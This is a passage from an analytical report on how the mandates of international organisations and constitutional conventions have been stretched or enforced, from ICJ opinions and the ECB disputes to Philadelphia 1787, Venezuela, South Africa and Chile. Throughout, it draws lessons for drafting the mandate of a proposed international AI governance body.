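The General Assembly created a force for the Middle East in 1956, during the Suez crisis, and the Security Council authorised a larger one for the Congo in 1960. The Assembly set aside $100 million for the Congo operation in the first ten months of 1961 alone. Several members, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay some or all of their share. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter allows the Assembly to divide among the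 members.

In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five that the disputed peacekeeping costs were expenses of the UN. Opponents objected that the General Assembly could not create the Middle East force, because the Charter requires it to refer questions that need "action" on peace and security to the Security Council. The majority took "action" to mean coercion, so the Assembly could create the force, which had entered Egypt with Egypt's consent. Opponents also argued that the Council should have settled the costs through special agreements with the states that supplied troops. The Court replied that the Charter did not leave the Council helpless in an emergency just because no such agreements had been concluded.

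The opinion is better known for its general reasoning that spending counts as an expense of the UN if it serves one of the UN's purposes. When the UN can justify an action as appropriate for one of those purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires". Action by the wrong organ would be an internal irregularity, and the UN might still owe the money, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign.

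The judges also explained that they gave the UN so much benefit of the doubt because, unlike many countries, it has no procedure for testing whether its official acts are valid. The Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give the International Court of Justice the final say on what the Charter means. The Court concluded that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".

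An outvoted member is therefore in a weak position, because the organ's decision that it may act is presumed correct and there is usually no procedure for rebutting that presumption. Judge Percy Spender, who voted with the majority, acknowledged in a separate opinion that majority rule within the UN could in practice allow acts beyond its powers, but he denied that an organ could change the Charter's meaning by repeating them.

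The International Court of Justice nevertheless gave considerable weight to practice. Opponents argued that members had to share only the ordinary administrative costs. The Court pointed out that the Assembly's annual resolutions on unforeseen costs had covered peace and security since 1947. Members had passed them without a dissenting vote in every year to 1959 except three, when the dispute was over medals for the Korean War. Governments that accept small items in a budget may therefore help establish the power to spend much larger sums.

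### How a vague purpose widens implied powers

In its 1949 opinion the Court judged an unwritten power by the organisation's duties, and in its 1962 opinion it judged an action by the organisation's purposes. Under both tests, how much the organisation may do depends on how its founders worded those duties and purposes. The UN's purposes run from international peace to economic and cultural cooperation, and the Court itself called them "broad indeed", though not unlimited. The Court's president, Bohdan Winiarski, dissented in 1962 partly for this reason. He argued that pursuing one of the UN's purposes does not in itself make an organ's action lawful, since the Charter also limits the means.

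An office whose only written power is to publish reports on serious AI incidents might obtain a company's logs through implied powers, but it would struggle to justify testing models that had caused no incident.

Suppose the founding text gives the office the same written power but describes its purpose as reducing the risk of serious incidents. Testing a model before release would serve that purpose, and delaying the release might too. Participants at the Bridgetown summit described the initiative they wanted as one to keep frontier AI under human control. If that were the office's purpose, its lawyers could connect almost any power over a laboratory to it. They would still have to show that the power was essential, but a company or government that objected would have much less text to rely on.

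A broad purpose does not always give an organisation the power it claims. The WHO's objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples, but it lost because its constitution also contained a long list of functions and another part of the UN system was already responsible for weapons. The requests also differed, since the UN wanted to protect its own staff, whereas the WHO wanted a ruling on how its members may fight wars. Judges may be more willing to imply a power that an organisation needs for its daily work than one that extends to its members' conduct, though a few opinions are weak evidence for such a rule.

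The safest course for drafters is to write down what a body may not do. In its WHO opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted a 1927 ruling on the European Commission of the Danube, which managed shipping on the river. Under that ruling, the commission could exercise its functions "to their full extent" except where its founding text restricted it. If an AI treaty does not mention compulsory inspection, the body's lawyers can argue that its tasks require such inspection, but they have very little basis for that argument if the treaty forbids inspectors to enter a laboratory without the state's consent. This matters for WAICO because China's public account of WAICO's broad aims mentions no such prohibition.

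### Liberia, Panama and the largest ship-owning nations

Courts can be much firmer when a founding text contains a precise rule. In January 1959 the UN's new shipping agency, the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), elected its Maritime Safety Committee. The agency's convention required 14 members from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety", at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

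By registered tonnage, Liberia ranked third among IMCO's members and Panama eighth. But foreigners owned much of this shipping and had registered it there for convenience. Britain argued that a nation's ships had to really belong to it and that neither country could contribute much to safety. The United States replied that the two countries had 15% of the world's active fleet between them. The IMCO Assembly voted on each country separately, rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and chose the countries ranked ninth and tenth instead. At Liberia's suggestion, it then asked the Court whether it had formed the committee lawfully.

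The Assembly's defenders relied on the word "elected", which normally implies a choice. In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the International Court of Justice answered that a free choice would let the Assembly exclude a country however large its fleet, making most of the rule pointless. The court also cited the drafting history. The first draft, in 1946, reserved nine of 12 seats for the largest ship-owning nations. India pressed for fewer, but every later version gave those nations a majority. "Elected" replaced "selected" only in the last days of drafting, apparently without discussion.

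The judges also had to decide how to measure ship ownership. They noted that IMCO used registered tonnage for other purposes. Four days after refusing Liberia a seat, the Assembly had set members' dues mainly by registered tonnage, so Liberia would pay as one of the leading shipping nations. The International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had not formed the committee lawfully. Its president, Helge Klaestad, dissented because he saw the interest in maritime safety as a separate condition.

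The members accepted the opinion. In April 1961 they dissolved the committee and decided to form a new one, as IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961) records. Liberia received a seat on the new committee, but Panama did not. The members later amended the rule so that the Assembly would elect eight of the committee's 16 members from among the ten largest shipowning states, according to a text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, an American government agency. The amendment gave them some of the choice they had tried to exercise by a simple vote.

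Compliance was relatively easy here because the rule contained a number, a majority had agreed to ask the question, and no state lost more than a committee seat. An AI treaty could face the same dispute if it reserved places for the states with the most computing power. An American company's data centre in the Gulf could be counted for the host state or for the United States, just as a foreign-owned ship under the Liberian flag could be counted for Liberia or for its owner's country. If the treaty did not specify how to count computing power, a majority could choose the method after seeing which states would get places under each one.

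### The Yugoslavia tribunal reviews its own creation

The UN Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in May 1993. Duško Tadić, the first person tried there, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. The UN Charter does not mention criminal tribunals, but the trial judges said they could not review the Council's decision.

In October 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber decided by four votes to one that it could rule on whether the Security Council had created it lawfully. The majority reasoned that a court must be able to determine whether it has jurisdiction, and that this one would have none if the Council had created it unlawfully. The judges added that the Charter does not place the Council above the law. They then unanimously rejected Tadić's challenge to the tribunal's creation. They read the list of steps short of force in Article 41 of the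 Charter as examples, and held that a tribunal could help to restore peace and that the choice of means belonged to the Council.

The decision shows that a court can examine the Council's powers without express authority to do so. It is harder to judge how well such review limits the Council. The appeals judges were ruling on whether their own tribunal was lawful, so they had an obvious reason to find that it was. If they had found it unlawful, Tadić could not have stood trial there, but they had no power to annul the Council's resolution.

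Tadić could raise the issue only because the tribunal was trying him. If an AI body had a panel that could penalise companies, a company facing a penalty could argue to the panel that governments had never given the body that power. A company harmed by a critical report would have no panel to argue to, because a body that only publishes reports does not need one.

### The European Central Bank and two courts

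The European Union has a court that can annul the acts of EU institutions. The EU treaties make the EU responsible for monetary policy in the countries that use the euro and leave economic policy mainly to national governments. They also forbid the European Central Bank (ECB) from financing governments directly.

In September 2012, during the euro debt crisis, the ECB announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of struggling member states. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, and others complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that this was economic policy presented as monetary policy. The German judges largely agreed, but in 2014 they referred the question to the EU's court, which they had never done before. In its *Gauweiler* judgment of June 2015, the EU court upheld the programme. It held that a measure counts as monetary policy if that is its objective, even if it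 also affects the wider economy. The German court accepted this with reservations a year later, and the ECB never used the programme.

A second dispute concerned a programme that the ECB did use. By 2020 the euro area's central banks had bought more than two trillion euros of public bonds under it to raise inflation towards the ECB's target. The German court again referred its doubts to the EU court, which found these purchases lawful too in its *Weiss* judgment of December 2018.

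On 5 May 2020, the German judges refused by seven votes to one to follow *Weiss*. They objected that nobody had weighed the programme's aim against its effects on savers, house prices and public debt. They reasoned that an institution can in effect extend its own powers if its stated objective decides whether it is within its mandate and a court checks only for obvious errors. The German court therefore declared that both the ECB and the EU court had acted ultra vires. It did not find that the ECB had unlawfully financed governments.

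This is close to Winiarski's objection of 1962, and it has some force. The line between monetary and economic policy is vague, and the ECB has an incentive to describe what it does as monetary. But the German court's solution has a serious weakness, because the same treaty could mean different things in different countries if each member's highest court could decide what the EU's institutions may do. The EU court responded within days that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law.

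The German judges could not annul the ECB's decisions, but they could give orders to German institutions. They told the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that it had weighed the effects. The ECB did not accept that it answered to a German court, but it discussed the programme's proportionality at its June meeting and let the Bundesbank pass documents on the subject to the German authorities. In July the German government and parliament said they were satisfied, and the purchases continued.

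The German court declined to take the matter further in 2021. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the German government had affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repetition. Neither court had withdrawn its claim to final authority over whether an EU body had exceeded its powers.

The immediate result was modest, since the ECB kept its programme and explained it more fully. The German court got even that much because the Bundesbank is the euro area's largest central bank and its withdrawal would have hurt the programme. A small country's court would have had less leverage. The judgment may also have encouraged other courts. In October 2021, during a dispute with the EU over the independence of Polish judges, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted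 with the Polish constitution.

An international body on frontier AI would probably depend on national agencies much as the ECB depends on national central banks, because those agencies would have the legal access to companies. If an American court held that a federal agency had no authority to send a company's test results abroad, the body would lose that evidence, even if the court claimed no power over the body itself.

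### Refusing to pay, comply or stay

Few international organisations have a court like the EU's. An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, unlike a judgment, is not binding unless a separate treaty makes it so. Only UN organs and agencies can request one, and only states can be parties to the Court's ordinary cases, so neither a government nor a company can sue an organisation there. If the United States wanted the Court to rule on whether the UN's AI panel had exceeded its mandate, it would most likely go through the General Assembly, where only one other country joined it in voting against the panel's members in February 2026.

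A state can sue other states over what they do under an organisation's decision, but this is slow. In 1992 Libya sued the United States and Britain at the International Court of Justice. Both wanted Libya to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Soon afterwards the Security Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The Court might have ruled on the limits of the Council's powers, but the parties ended the cases in 2003 before it did.

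States that believe an organisation has gone too far therefore tend to act on their own. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay after the Certain Expenses opinion had settled the law. By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union was more than two years behind on its payments and, under the Charter, should have lost its vote in the General Assembly. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held almost an entire session without formal votes. In 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty and said that it too might withhold money in future.

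Other states have refused to comply. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions against Libya unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands that August. States can also leave an international body. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 over what it saw as political bias and poor management.

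These responses work best for states whose money or cooperation an organisation cannot easily replace. The African governments had to act together to achieve what the Soviet Union could do alone. None of the objectors had to prove that the organisation had exceeded its powers, so a government can use the same methods against a body that has acted within its treaty.

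## Constitutional conventions that kept or broke their instructions

Whoever calls a convention to write or revise a constitution usually tries to limit what it may change. Congress and several states did this before the Philadelphia convention of 1787, as did politicians and judges in Colombia, Venezuela, South Africa and Chile between 1990 and 2023. Objectors could often turn to a court, a legislature or the voters, which governments can rarely do when they think an international organisation has gone too far. These cases therefore show who enforced the limits as well as who objected.

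### From a trade meeting to Philadelphia

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress could not regulate trade. Amending the Articles required the agreement of Congress and all 13 state legislatures, and no amendment had ever passed. In January 1786 Virginia's legislature appointed commissioners to discuss common trade rules with other states, as historian John Kaminski recounts in *The Ratification Clause* (Heritage Foundation, 2025).

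Only 12 commissioners, from five states, met in Annapolis in September 1786. Their report appears in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md., 11–14 September 1786* (2024). Four of the states had sent their commissioners to discuss only trade, while New Jersey had added "other important matters". The commissioners decided that too few states were present to carry out this task. They instead called for a convention in Philadelphia the following May to consider whatever the federal government needed, and admitted that they might "seem to exceed the strict bounds of their appointment".

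They argued that the power to regulate trade affected so much of the federal system that granting it might require adjusting other parts. This was a reasonable point about trade, but a body with almost any subject could use the same argument to ask for a wider mandate.

Congress took five months to respond to the Annapolis plan. A committee endorsed it by a majority of one, according to *Elliot's Debates, Volume 5*. Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention* explains that some states did not want to send anyone until Congress had authorised the meeting and limited its scope. New York's delegates proposed a separate convention to revise the Articles, with the date and place left blank, but only three states voted to take up their motion and four voted against.

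Massachusetts then offered a compromise, which Congress adopted on 21 February 1787. Delegates would still meet in Philadelphia on the planned date, but "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation", and Congress and the states would have to approve the result. The full text, in the Center's *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787* (2024), also expresses a hope for "a firm national government" and asks for changes that would make the constitution adequate to the country's needs. Delegates who wanted to do more than revise the Articles could appeal to these broader aims.

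### Thirteen sets of instructions, less one

Rhode Island sent nobody to Philadelphia. The other 12 states gave their delegates commissions, and Teaching American History's *Documents Illustrative of the Formation of the Union of the American States* reprints many of these. Six states had acted before Congress did, or seven counting New Hampshire, although it didn't appoint its delegates until June.

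The states' commissions differed a good deal. Pennsylvania's delegates could discuss "all such alterations and further Provisions" as would make the federal constitution fully adequate. New Jersey's could consider trade "and other important objects". Massachusetts and New York copied Congress's phrase "sole and express purpose". Connecticut quoted it too, but then told its delegates to discuss any changes that fitted "the general Principles of Republican Government", so it is unclear how tightly the state meant to bind them.

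Delaware gave its delegates wide powers, but the act in the Center's *Delaware, 3 February 1787* (2024) barred them from changing the rule that each state had one vote in Congress. When the convention first discussed voting by population, on 30 May, George Read of Delaware warned that his delegation might have to leave, and the others postponed the question. In July the convention gave the states equal votes in the Senate and seats by population in the House of Representatives. Taken literally, the instruction ruled this out, because it protected equal votes in Congress as a whole. Delaware's delegates signed anyway, and Delaware became the first state to ratify. The instruction had worked well as a bargaining position, and nobody in Delaware wanted to enforce it for the House.

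New York's instruction had less effect. Two of its three delegates, Robert Yates and John Lansing, went home on 10 July and later told their governor that the convention had exceeded its powers. Alexander Hamilton, the third, could not cast New York's vote alone, so the convention continued without the vote of one of the states most likely to object.

Other delegates had raised the same complaint inside the hall. In June William Paterson of New Jersey presented a plan that would have amended the Articles and kept the rule of unanimity. He and Lansing argued that the delegates had no authority to go further. Edmund Randolph of Virginia replied that it would be a betrayal not to propose what was necessary when the republic was in danger. The convention preferred Randolph's plan by seven states to three, with Maryland divided.

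### Nine states instead of thirteen

The delegates knew that one state could block an amendment, because several amendments had failed after all but one or two legislatures had accepted them. They also expected state legislators to resist a constitution that reduced their own power. Rufus King of Massachusetts preferred elected conventions, partly because supporters would have to persuade only one chamber instead of the two in nearly every legislature.

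On 31 August only Maryland voted to require ratification by all 13 states. A proposal for ten lost by seven states to four, and nine won by eight to three. Randolph had pointed out that nine was familiar, since the Articles required nine states to agree to declare war, borrow money or make treaties. The delegates also agreed that the Constitution would apply only among the states that ratified it.

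The delegates then dropped the requirement that Congress approve the text. Thomas FitzSimons of Pennsylvania explained that this would spare Congress from acting inconsistently with the Articles, the source of its authority. His remark is good evidence that at least some delegates understood they were departing from the legal procedure.

In Congress, Richard Henry Lee and Nathan Dane wanted to tell the states that the convention had broken both the Articles and the February resolution. Supporters of the Constitution had a large majority but wanted no sign of a quarrel. The two sides agreed to send the text to the states without approving it and to remove the debate from the official journal. Their resolution began "Resolved Unanimously", which made sending the text look like an endorsement, and George Washington wrote to Madison that the apparent unanimity would have its effect.

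New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. The US Senate Manual lists 11 ratifications by the time the new government began in March 1789. North Carolina ratified that November. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790, just after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

### Did the delegates act lawfully?

James Madison answered the charge that the convention had exceeded its instructions in *Federalist 40*, an essay of January 1788. He read the February resolution as setting an end, a government adequate to the union's needs, and a means, changes to the Articles. If the two conflicted, he argued, the delegates had to sacrifice the less important means. He added that nobody could say how many alterations turn an old document into a new one, and that the convention had only made a recommendation, which would have no force until the people accepted it. He conceded that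 the nine-state rule departed from the instructions, but argued that it would be absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve.

His first argument is too broad. Almost every limit on a body restricts how it may pursue some larger end, so a body that may ignore such limits whenever it thinks the end requires it has hardly any limits. His argument about recommendations is better, since an overreaching proposal harms nobody who can refuse it, but he leaves out how the convention shaped the states' choice. States had to accept or reject the text as a whole, and the convention had turned down Randolph's request for a second convention to consider their amendments.

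The lawyer Michael Farris defends the delegates on different grounds. In *Defying conventional wisdom* he points out that the Articles made no provision for a convention, and argues that the authority to hold one came from the states, which appointed and instructed the delegates. Arms and the Law's *Interesting research on the Constitutional Convention* (2017) summarises his finding that only a few states limited their delegates to amendments. An advocacy essay, *Relax. The Constitution is Constitutional* (2013), counts seven delegates under such limits, from Massachusetts and New York, and concludes that only King and Nathaniel Gorham arguably exceeded their authority by signing. That count leaves out Delaware's exception and takes the generous reading of Connecticut's act, but most delegates did have commissions broad enough for what they proposed.

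Farris is less convincing on ratification. In an earlier article, *Was the Constitution Illegally Adopted?* (2011), he argues that all 13 legislatures accepted the new procedure before the Constitution took effect, which would satisfy the old rule of unanimity. Eleven legislatures called conventions that ratified the Constitution, and North Carolina's called one that declined to ratify it. But Rhode Island's legislature instead put the text to town meetings, where voters rejected it by 2,708 to 237 while most supporters stayed away.

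A legislature that asks its voters about a proposal does not clearly agree, by doing so, that nine other states may abandon the existing union. The Articles of Confederation also required Congress to agree to any change. Farris says Congress unanimously approved the Constitution, but Kaminski says it deliberately sent the text to the states without approving it.

Scholars on the other side accept that the founders broke the law but disagree about what follows. Klarman (2011) calls the convention a "technically illegal proceeding", and in *The Framers' Coup* (2016) he presents it as the work of men with much less faith in democracy than the public had. Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal argue in *Our Unconventional Founding* (1995) that the founders made up for the illegality by winning one public contest after another. Farris objects that they use this history to justify later constitutional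 changes made outside the official procedure, during Reconstruction and in the twentieth century. He has a stake in the question too, since he co-founded a campaign for a new convention, which would be harder to promote if the 1787 convention had been lawless.

On balance, most delegates acted within their states' commissions, but the convention as a whole went beyond Congress's resolution. The switch to ratification by nine states broke the Articles. The states that ratified had consented to this, so the states with a real grievance were North Carolina and Rhode Island, whose partners left a union that all of them had promised would be perpetual.

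### Could states limit a new American convention?

Article V of the US Constitution provides two ways to propose amendments. Congress can propose them by a two-thirds vote in each house, or two-thirds of the state legislatures, now 34, can apply for a convention, which Congress "shall" then call, as Paulsen (2011) points out. Three-quarters of the states (38) must then ratify. Congress decides whether state legislatures or state conventions ratify, and it has chosen conventions only once, to end Prohibition, according to the official Constitution Annotated (2022). No convention to propose amendments has met under Article V, so nobody knows whether one called to discuss a balanced budget could also propose to abolish the Senate.

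The law professor Michael Rappaport (2012) argues that an Article V convention is legally bound by the limits that the states and Congress set, and is not an unlimited assembly of the people. One reason is that the procedure exists to let the states obtain an amendment that Congress will not propose, and they would seldom use it if they had to put the whole Constitution at risk to get one change. Conventions of states before 1787 also usually had a stated subject, as the Annapolis Convention did.

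Opponents start from the wording of Article V. Charles Black, a Yale law professor, argued in the 1960s and 1970s that it describes a convention free to propose whatever amendments it thinks fit. He concluded that Congress should ignore a legislature's request for a convention on one subject, because Article V does not offer one. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours a convention, quotes a similar argument from the law professor John Yoo, who finds nothing in the text that lets Congress or the states restrict a convention's scope. Opponents can also quote Madison's letter of November 1788, cited in Woodruff's *Caution and the Constitution*, in which Madison said he would tremble for the result of a second convention.

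The two sides also disagree about enforcement. Stern (2017), in *How the Hamilton Electors Show that an Article V Convention Cannot Run Away*, notes that at least seven states had passed laws to restrict their delegates. A state could demand an oath, disqualify a delegate who strayed from the subject, or impose penalties. The Hamilton electors were members of the electoral college who tried to vote against their pledges in 2016. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that states may enforce such pledges, which helps his case, though it has not ruled on convention delegates. A state could recall its own delegates if they strayed, but if 30 states liked what their delegates were doing, the other 20 would need help from Congress or the courts.

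The last safeguard the Texas foundation cites is ratification, because 13 states can block any amendment. Critics answer that the Philadelphia convention also changed the ratification rule. That change worked only because Congress sent the text to the states and they went along with it, so a new convention that tried this would need similar cooperation.

According to The New York Review of Books, 28 legislatures had applied for a convention on a balanced budget by about June 2023, six short of the number needed. By 2022, 19 legislatures had passed a broader request from Farris's organisation, Convention of States, covering federal spending, federal powers and term limits. These totals are open to argument because some applications are decades old, their wording varies, several states have withdrawn theirs, and Congress has never passed a law on how to count them. The count also depends on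 whether states can limit a convention. If they can, Congress has to group the applications by subject, but if Black was right, most of them may be void.

Rappaport concludes in *The Convention Method for Proposing Amendments* that fear of a runaway convention has been enough to block the procedure, even though a runaway convention would be unconstitutional. States have much more practice with conventions, and *The Common Law of Constitutional Conventions* recommends that practice as a guide for a federal one. In 1947, for example, New Jersey's voters approved a convention that was barred from changing how counties were represented in the legislature. The convention left representation alone, and voters accepted its constitution that November. Conventions that follow their instructions probably tend to be little known, and few people outside New Jersey have heard of this one.

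### Constituent power

People who say that nobody can limit a constitutional convention usually rely on the theory of *constituent power*, the power to make a constitution. The French priest and politician Emmanuel Sieyès set it out in 1789. In his theory, parliaments, courts and presidents hold constituted powers, which they get from a constitution, but the nation exists before the constitution it makes and so cannot be bound by it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt later made the idea more radical, arguing that the people's decision about their political existence needs no legal basis.

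The argument for an unlimited assembly needs the further premise that the assembly *is* the people for this purpose. Steilen describes an American version of this premise, the view that conventions represent the people in their sovereign capacity, and quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote that the people could act safely and wisely on a constitution only by assembling in convention. But Marshall was describing the conventions that accepted or refused the Constitution in 1787–90, not a claim by any of them to govern.

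Drawing on older American debates, Partlett (2017) argues that even if the people have a revolutionary right to remake their constitution, their elected assembly does not thereby gain any inherent power to pass laws or displace existing institutions. Pennsylvania's supreme court took much the same view in 1873, when it stopped a state convention from running the ratification vote in Philadelphia with its own election officials. The court reasoned that the voters had authorised a convention under a statute, not a rival government.

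Partlett's logic seems right. An assembly is a few dozen or a few hundred people elected under somebody's rules. Even if the people have unlimited power, they can hire an agent for a limited job. But an unsound theory can still be useful in politics, and two South American assemblies used the theory that an assembly's power is unlimited to great effect.

### Colombia and Venezuela

Only Congress could amend Colombia's constitution of 1886, and its attempts at reform kept failing. In March 1990, amid a wave of political murders, students persuaded many voters to cast an unofficial ballot calling for a constituent assembly. The government used emergency powers to hold an official vote in May, and the proposal won easily. The new president, César Gaviria, then agreed on a list of subjects with the main parties and issued a decree confining the assembly to those subjects.

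On 9 October 1990 a narrow majority of the Supreme Court upheld the decree but struck out the list. The judges reasoned that the nation was the original constituent power and that no constituted authority, including the president, could restrict what it did. By the time Colombians elected the assembly two months later, the court had removed the limits it might have enforced.

Colombia's constituent assembly wrote an entirely new constitution, cut short the term of the sitting Congress, and put the text into force in July 1991 without a referendum. But it finished within its 150-day limit, and its members accepted a ban on standing in the next election to Congress. No party had a majority of the 70 elected seats, so liberals, conservatives and former guerrillas had to bargain over each article. That probably restrained the assembly more than any agenda would have.

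Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 on a promise to replace the 1961 constitution, which did not provide for a constituent assembly. The Supreme Court let him ask voters for one. In April 1999, before the referendum, the court made the electoral authorities delete a phrase that described the assembly as an "original power". The rules that voters approved still required the assembly to respect democratic guarantees and fundamental rights.

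Chávez's supporters won roughly two-thirds of the vote but more than 90% of the seats, because the electoral system favoured the largest group. In August the assembly declared that it held original power after all. It severely restricted Congress and set up a commission to purge the judiciary. The Supreme Court gave way, and its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered. Voters approved the new constitution in December. A week later the assembly dismissed Congress and the Supreme Court under a transitional decree that had not been on the ballot.

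The limit in Venezuela was clearer than the one in Colombia, since a court had considered the claim of original power and removed it from the text. The limit still failed because the assembly threatened the judges who would have enforced it, and the president and the army did not protect them. The referendum could not substitute for that enforcement, because voters had no way to approve the constitution while rejecting what the assembly had done to the courts.

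### South Africa's 34 principles

In South Africa the two main parties disagreed about who should write the constitution. The National Party, which had run the apartheid state, wanted guarantees before it gave up power. The African National Congress (ANC) wanted an elected body to draft it, because the existing parliament represented only a minority of the people. In 1993 they settled on two stages. Negotiators wrote an interim constitution with a list of principles, and the parliament elected in April 1994 would write a final constitution that followed those principles.

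South Africa's interim constitution set out 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow. The last was added shortly before the 1994 election to bring in Afrikaner nationalists who wanted recognition of self-determination. The principles required regular elections, independent courts and protected rights, for example, and the final text could not leave the provinces with substantially less power than they had under the interim one. Parliament could not amend the principles. It had two years to adopt the final constitution and needed a two-thirds majority, which the ANC narrowly lacked on its own. A new Constitutional Court then had to certify that the text complied with every principle before it could take effect.

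The assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996, just inside the deadline and with nearly 90% of its members in favour. Four months later the court unanimously refused to certify it. The judges found that most of the text complied, but that it took too much power from the provinces, made the bill of rights too easy to amend, gave the auditor-general and the public protector too little independence, and shielded a labour law from constitutional review. The assembly changed these provisions in October, and the court certified the new version on 4 December.

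South Africa's Constitutional Assembly is the clearest case of a convention that broke its instructions and then obeyed them. Obeying was easier because the ANC had helped to write the principles and could not describe them as somebody else's. The court's objections were also specific enough to resolve in a few weeks. The interim constitution stayed in force, so the judges could reject the draft without leaving the country ungoverned. In Venezuela, by contrast, the court faced an assembly that was ready to govern without it.

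The ANC would arguably have accepted the principles on elections and independent courts anyway, so the court enforced very little by applying them. That is harder to argue for provincial powers, because the ANC had wanted a more centralised state and had to rewrite its own text.

### Chile's two attempts

After mass protests in late 2019, Chile's Congress wrote the rules for a convention into the existing constitution. The new text had to respect Chile's character as a republic, its democratic system, final court judgments, and treaties in force. The convention needed the votes of two-thirds of its members to approve each provision, and it could not change that rule or take over the work of other institutions. In October 2020, 78% of voters backed drafting a new constitution.

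A quarter of the 155 members could bring a complaint to five Supreme Court judges chosen by lot, but only about procedure. No court could review the content of the draft. Congress had set four limits on that content but gave nobody the job of enforcing them before the final referendum.

Before the first session of Chile's convention, 34 members declared that the agreed rules did not bind them, the same claim to constituent power that had been made in Venezuela. The convention still kept the two-thirds rule and finished on time, in July 2022. The president, Congress and the courts were all still working, and the members who wanted to defy the rules were a minority. In September, 62% of voters rejected the draft constitution in a compulsory vote.

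The referendum was a strong check on whether the text was popular, but it did not check whether the convention had kept to its mandate. Voters disliked particular proposals, such as the description of Chile as a plurinational state, and many distrusted the convention itself. They could have rejected a text that respected all four limits or accepted one that broke them.

Party leaders drew up tighter rules for the second attempt. Congress set 12 principles and appointed 24 experts to write a first draft. Voters elected a council of about 50 members to revise it. Unlike in the first attempt, a committee of 14 jurists could rule during drafting on whether a provision broke one of the principles. But the right-wing Republican Party, which had never wanted a new constitution, came first in the council election and moved the draft towards its own views. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected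 that text too, and Chile kept its old constitution.

The first draft was too far left for most voters and the second too far right, though Congress had set much stricter limits the second time. A reviewing committee can keep a text within agreed limits, but those limits may still allow a good deal that the public will not accept.

### Who enforced the limits

| Convention | Limit | What happened | Who decided |
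|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia 1787 | Revise the Articles only | The delegates proposed a new constitution | Congress passed it on, and the states ratified |
| Philadelphia 1787 | All 13 states must agree | The delegates replaced this with nine | The states that ratified |
| Colombia 1991 | Agreed list of subjects | Removed before the assembly met | The Supreme Court |
| Colombia 1991 | 150 days | Held | The assembly |
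| Venezuela 1999 | No original power | The assembly claimed it anyway | Nobody able to stop it |
| South Africa 1994–96 | 34 principles | Broken in places, then met | The Constitutional Court |
| Chile 2021–22 | Two-thirds rule | Held | The convention's own majority |
| Chile 2021–22 | Approval by referendum | The text failed | Voters |
| Chile 2023 | Approval by referendum | The text failed | Voters |

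Time limits and voting rules held better than limits on subject matter, presumably because everyone can see when somebody breaks them. People have argued for two centuries about whether the US Constitution "revised" the Articles of Confederation. Limits on subject matter did hold in South Africa, where an outside body that everyone had agreed on beforehand had to act before the text could take effect.

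The balance of power inside and outside the assembly explains these results better than the theory that constitution-making assemblies are unlimited by nature, which the cases do not support. South Africa's assembly accepted a court's veto, although it had at least as good a claim to speak for its people as Venezuela's did. Colombia's judges believed the theory and acted on it. In Venezuela, the claim to unlimited power succeeded because one movement controlled the presidency and nearly the whole assembly. The same claim failed in Chile because its supporters controlled neither.

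### One people or many states

These conventions differ from an international body in whom their outcome can bind. A constitutional convention acts for one people, and a majority of that people can bind the rest. If 62% of Chileans had accepted the 2022 text, the other 38% would have lived under it too, and no region could have opted out. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a government that dislikes the outcome can stay out.

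Constituent power does not transfer to an international body, because it rests on a people with authority over its own government, and no world electorate has that authority over the governments of the United States and China. A treaty conference that claimed original power would have no Congress to dissolve or judges to dismiss, and it would lose its members.

The Philadelphia convention is closer to an international conference than the other cases, which is part of its appeal to people who want to copy it for AI. Its delegates voted by state, under instructions from governments that had kept most of their sovereignty, and the Constitution bound only the states that ratified it. Nine states could not legally impose it on Rhode Island, but they could form a new union without Rhode Island and then threaten its trade. Countries today could do much the same with a treaty.

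But the founders also bypassed the state legislatures by asking elected conventions to approve the text. They could do that because Americans already accepted that the people of a state ranked above its legislature, and because the legislatures agreed to hold the elections. An international body has no way to bypass a reluctant government and seek approval from its citizens. The states of 1787 had also just fought a war together, shared a language and a Congress, and most feared what would happen to them if the union failed. Even so, the Constitution passed by only 89 votes to 79 in Virginia and 30 to 27 in New York.

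## Conferences and treaty talks and the mandates that opened them

Governments can refuse to join a treaty, so the conveners of treaty talks have less to fear from delegates who exceed their mandate than from deadlock or a treaty that the most important countries don't join. The mandate affects both of these risks because it influences who takes part, which arguments the delegates inherit and who can block a result. The six cases below run from the first attempt to control atomic weapons, in 1946, to talks on autonomous weapons and plastics that were still continuing in December 2026.

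### The UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1946

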